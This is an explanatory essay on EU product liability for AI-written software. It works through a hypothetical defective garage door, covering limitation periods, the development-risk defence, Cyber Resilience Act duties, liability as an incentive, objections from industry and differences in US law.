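Suppose a company sells an electric garage door in March 2027, with control software that an AI wrote. The door should reverse if it touches anything while closing. In June 2035, the power dips briefly as the door comes down. The software restarts without its obstacle check, and the door breaks a visitor's shoulder. In July, a new AI model finds the flaw in minutes.

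The visitor now knows about the defect, so the three-year limit would run until July 2038. But the ten-year cut-off falls in March 2037, which leaves about 20 months to sue.

Proving the defect should be fairly easy, even without the new model. A garage door that closes on a person has obviously malfunctioned, and a broken shoulder is typical of such a defect, so the court would presume that the door was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The company could still try to show, for example, that the owner had disconnected a sensor.

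The rule on complexity would matter more for a ventilation system that sometimes let in too little air. A resident who fell ill might have no obvious malfunction to point to. A newer AI model could find the flaw, which would give the resident direct proof. If it found nothing, the manufacturer would probably cite that as evidence that the software was sound, but the evidence would be weak because newer models also miss serious bugs, as they did in OpenVM.

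In the garage door case, the company's best defence is that the defect was undiscoverable. A model's ability to find the flaw in 2035 doesn't show that anyone could have found it in 2027, but the company would have to prove that the best methods available then could not have revealed it. It would probably fail, because engineers could have cut the power at different moments and watched the door.

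A subtler flaw would be harder to judge, because an expensive search, such as formal verification, might have exposed it. The directive does not specify whether a defect "could be discovered" if the search would have cost fifty times as much as writing the program. One AI review that missed the flaw would be weak evidence that it was undiscoverable, since the search that found the OpenBSD bug took a thousand runs. By 2035 the models of 2027 may no longer be available for a new test, which would hurt the manufacturer most because it has the burden of proof.

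The defence may also fail if the company can still send updates to the door. Under the directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it, and the defence refers to knowledge during that period as well as at the time of sale. On the most natural reading, the defence would fail if a model could have found the flaw in 2033, because the company could have used that model and repaired the door. A manufacturer might argue that only knowledge at the date of sale counts, and courts have yet to decide. If they accept the wider reading, companies will have a strong reason to re-audit old software whenever better models appear.

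The result can also depend on the country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the rule about complexity easier to rely on.

Small changes to the facts would change the outcome:

| Change to the garage door case | Likely result |
|---|---|
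| The accident happens in May 2037 | No claim under the directive, though national law on negligence may help |
| No method of 2027 could have found the flaw, and the door can't receive updates | The company escapes liability in Germany but not in Finland |
| No method of 2027 could have found it, but a model of 2033 could, and the door can receive updates | The company probably pays |
| The door damages only a delivery firm's van | No claim under the directive |

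### The Cyber Resilience Act

Liability gives companies a financial reason to maintain old software, and EU law also directly requires them to fix security flaws. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must test their products' security regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter.

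These duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed giving standards bodies two more months to write the technical standards, but the proposal didn't change the Act's own dates (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, 2026).

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the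 same, but the final report is due within a month.

The Act covers only some latent defects. The garage door's fault counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it. The manufacturer has to report only once it knows about an attack, so a flaw that nobody has noticed goes unreported. Because the company sold the door in March 2027, before the main duties apply, it would have to report attacks but would not have to provide five years of support. It would have to provide that support for a door first sold in 2028.

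The Act may also help with later lawsuits, because it requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after placing a product on the market, which is the time limit for most people to sue.

### Liability as a form of oversight

Liability can work even when no regulator understands the design. A court can establish that a door closed on someone without knowing how the door's software works. The company, which knows the product best, then decides whether to pay for more testing, a simpler design or a search for defects by a newer AI model.

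But delay weakens this incentive. Suppose a hidden flaw will injure ten people in the eighth year after sale, at a cost of €40,000 each. An extra check before sale costs €100,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. If the company had to pay the €400,000 immediately, the check would save it €200,000 on average, more than the check costs. But a company that expects a 10% annual return on its money values €400,000 due in eight years at only about €187,000 today, so the check saves it about €93,000 on average, which is less than the check costs.

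The company must also still exist. If it is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or from the company's authorised representative in the EU. Wagner notes that these representatives often act for many foreign manufacturers and reportedly aren't always financially sound. He suggests requiring them to buy liability insurance. Countries may set up funds for people who can't collect compensation, but the directive doesn't oblige them to.

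Evidence can also disappear, and a court can't order a company to disclose records it deleted years ago. The record of which model wrote a piece of code may be especially hard to recover, since many AI-written commits carry no signature. The injured person doesn't need that record to sue the product's manufacturer, but the manufacturer may need it to learn which of its other products contain code from the same model.

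Liability is weakest where each person loses little. If faulty heating software wastes €3 of gas a year in each of a million homes, the total loss is €3 million a year, but hardly anyone would sue over €3. The directive doesn't cover higher bills anyway. The new rules help somewhat with small property damage. They abolish the old €500 deductible, and an organisation can sue on behalf of many people if national law allows it.

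### Objections from industry

Companies have complained that the new rules are too burdensome, discourage innovation and will encourage a claims industry. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's chambers of industry and commerce object to the rules on disclosing evidence on grounds of procedural fairness.

The argument about innovation is most serious for designs that people can't interpret. Manufacturers of these designs are more likely to face the presumption about complexity than manufacturers whose products are easy to examine. They might have to pay for an injury their product didn't cause, because they couldn't explain the design. Companies could respond by avoiding such designs even when they are safer.

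Supporters can reply that the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. They can add that the manufacturer chose the design and has the best evidence about it. Without the presumption, the injured person would bear the loss from a design that nobody can explain. Courts must also limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Wagner's only answer to the general complaints is that they come too late, since Germany has to implement the directive. But he supports wider access to evidence and would extend it to all civil cases. To protect companies, he proposes a procedure in which only the court and neutral experts see confidential material.

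Politicians are still arguing about whether the EU needs more liability rules for AI. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act is enough. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposal.

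### The United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead. In many states, someone who blames a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible. A newer AI model that finds and repairs a flaw could help them show this, but only if the repair was also feasible when the company sold the product.

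American claimants usually have broader access to a company's records before trial than European ones, and juries can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Cut-off periods vary by state, and some states have none for most products. There, a person injured by the garage door in its eleventh year could still sue.
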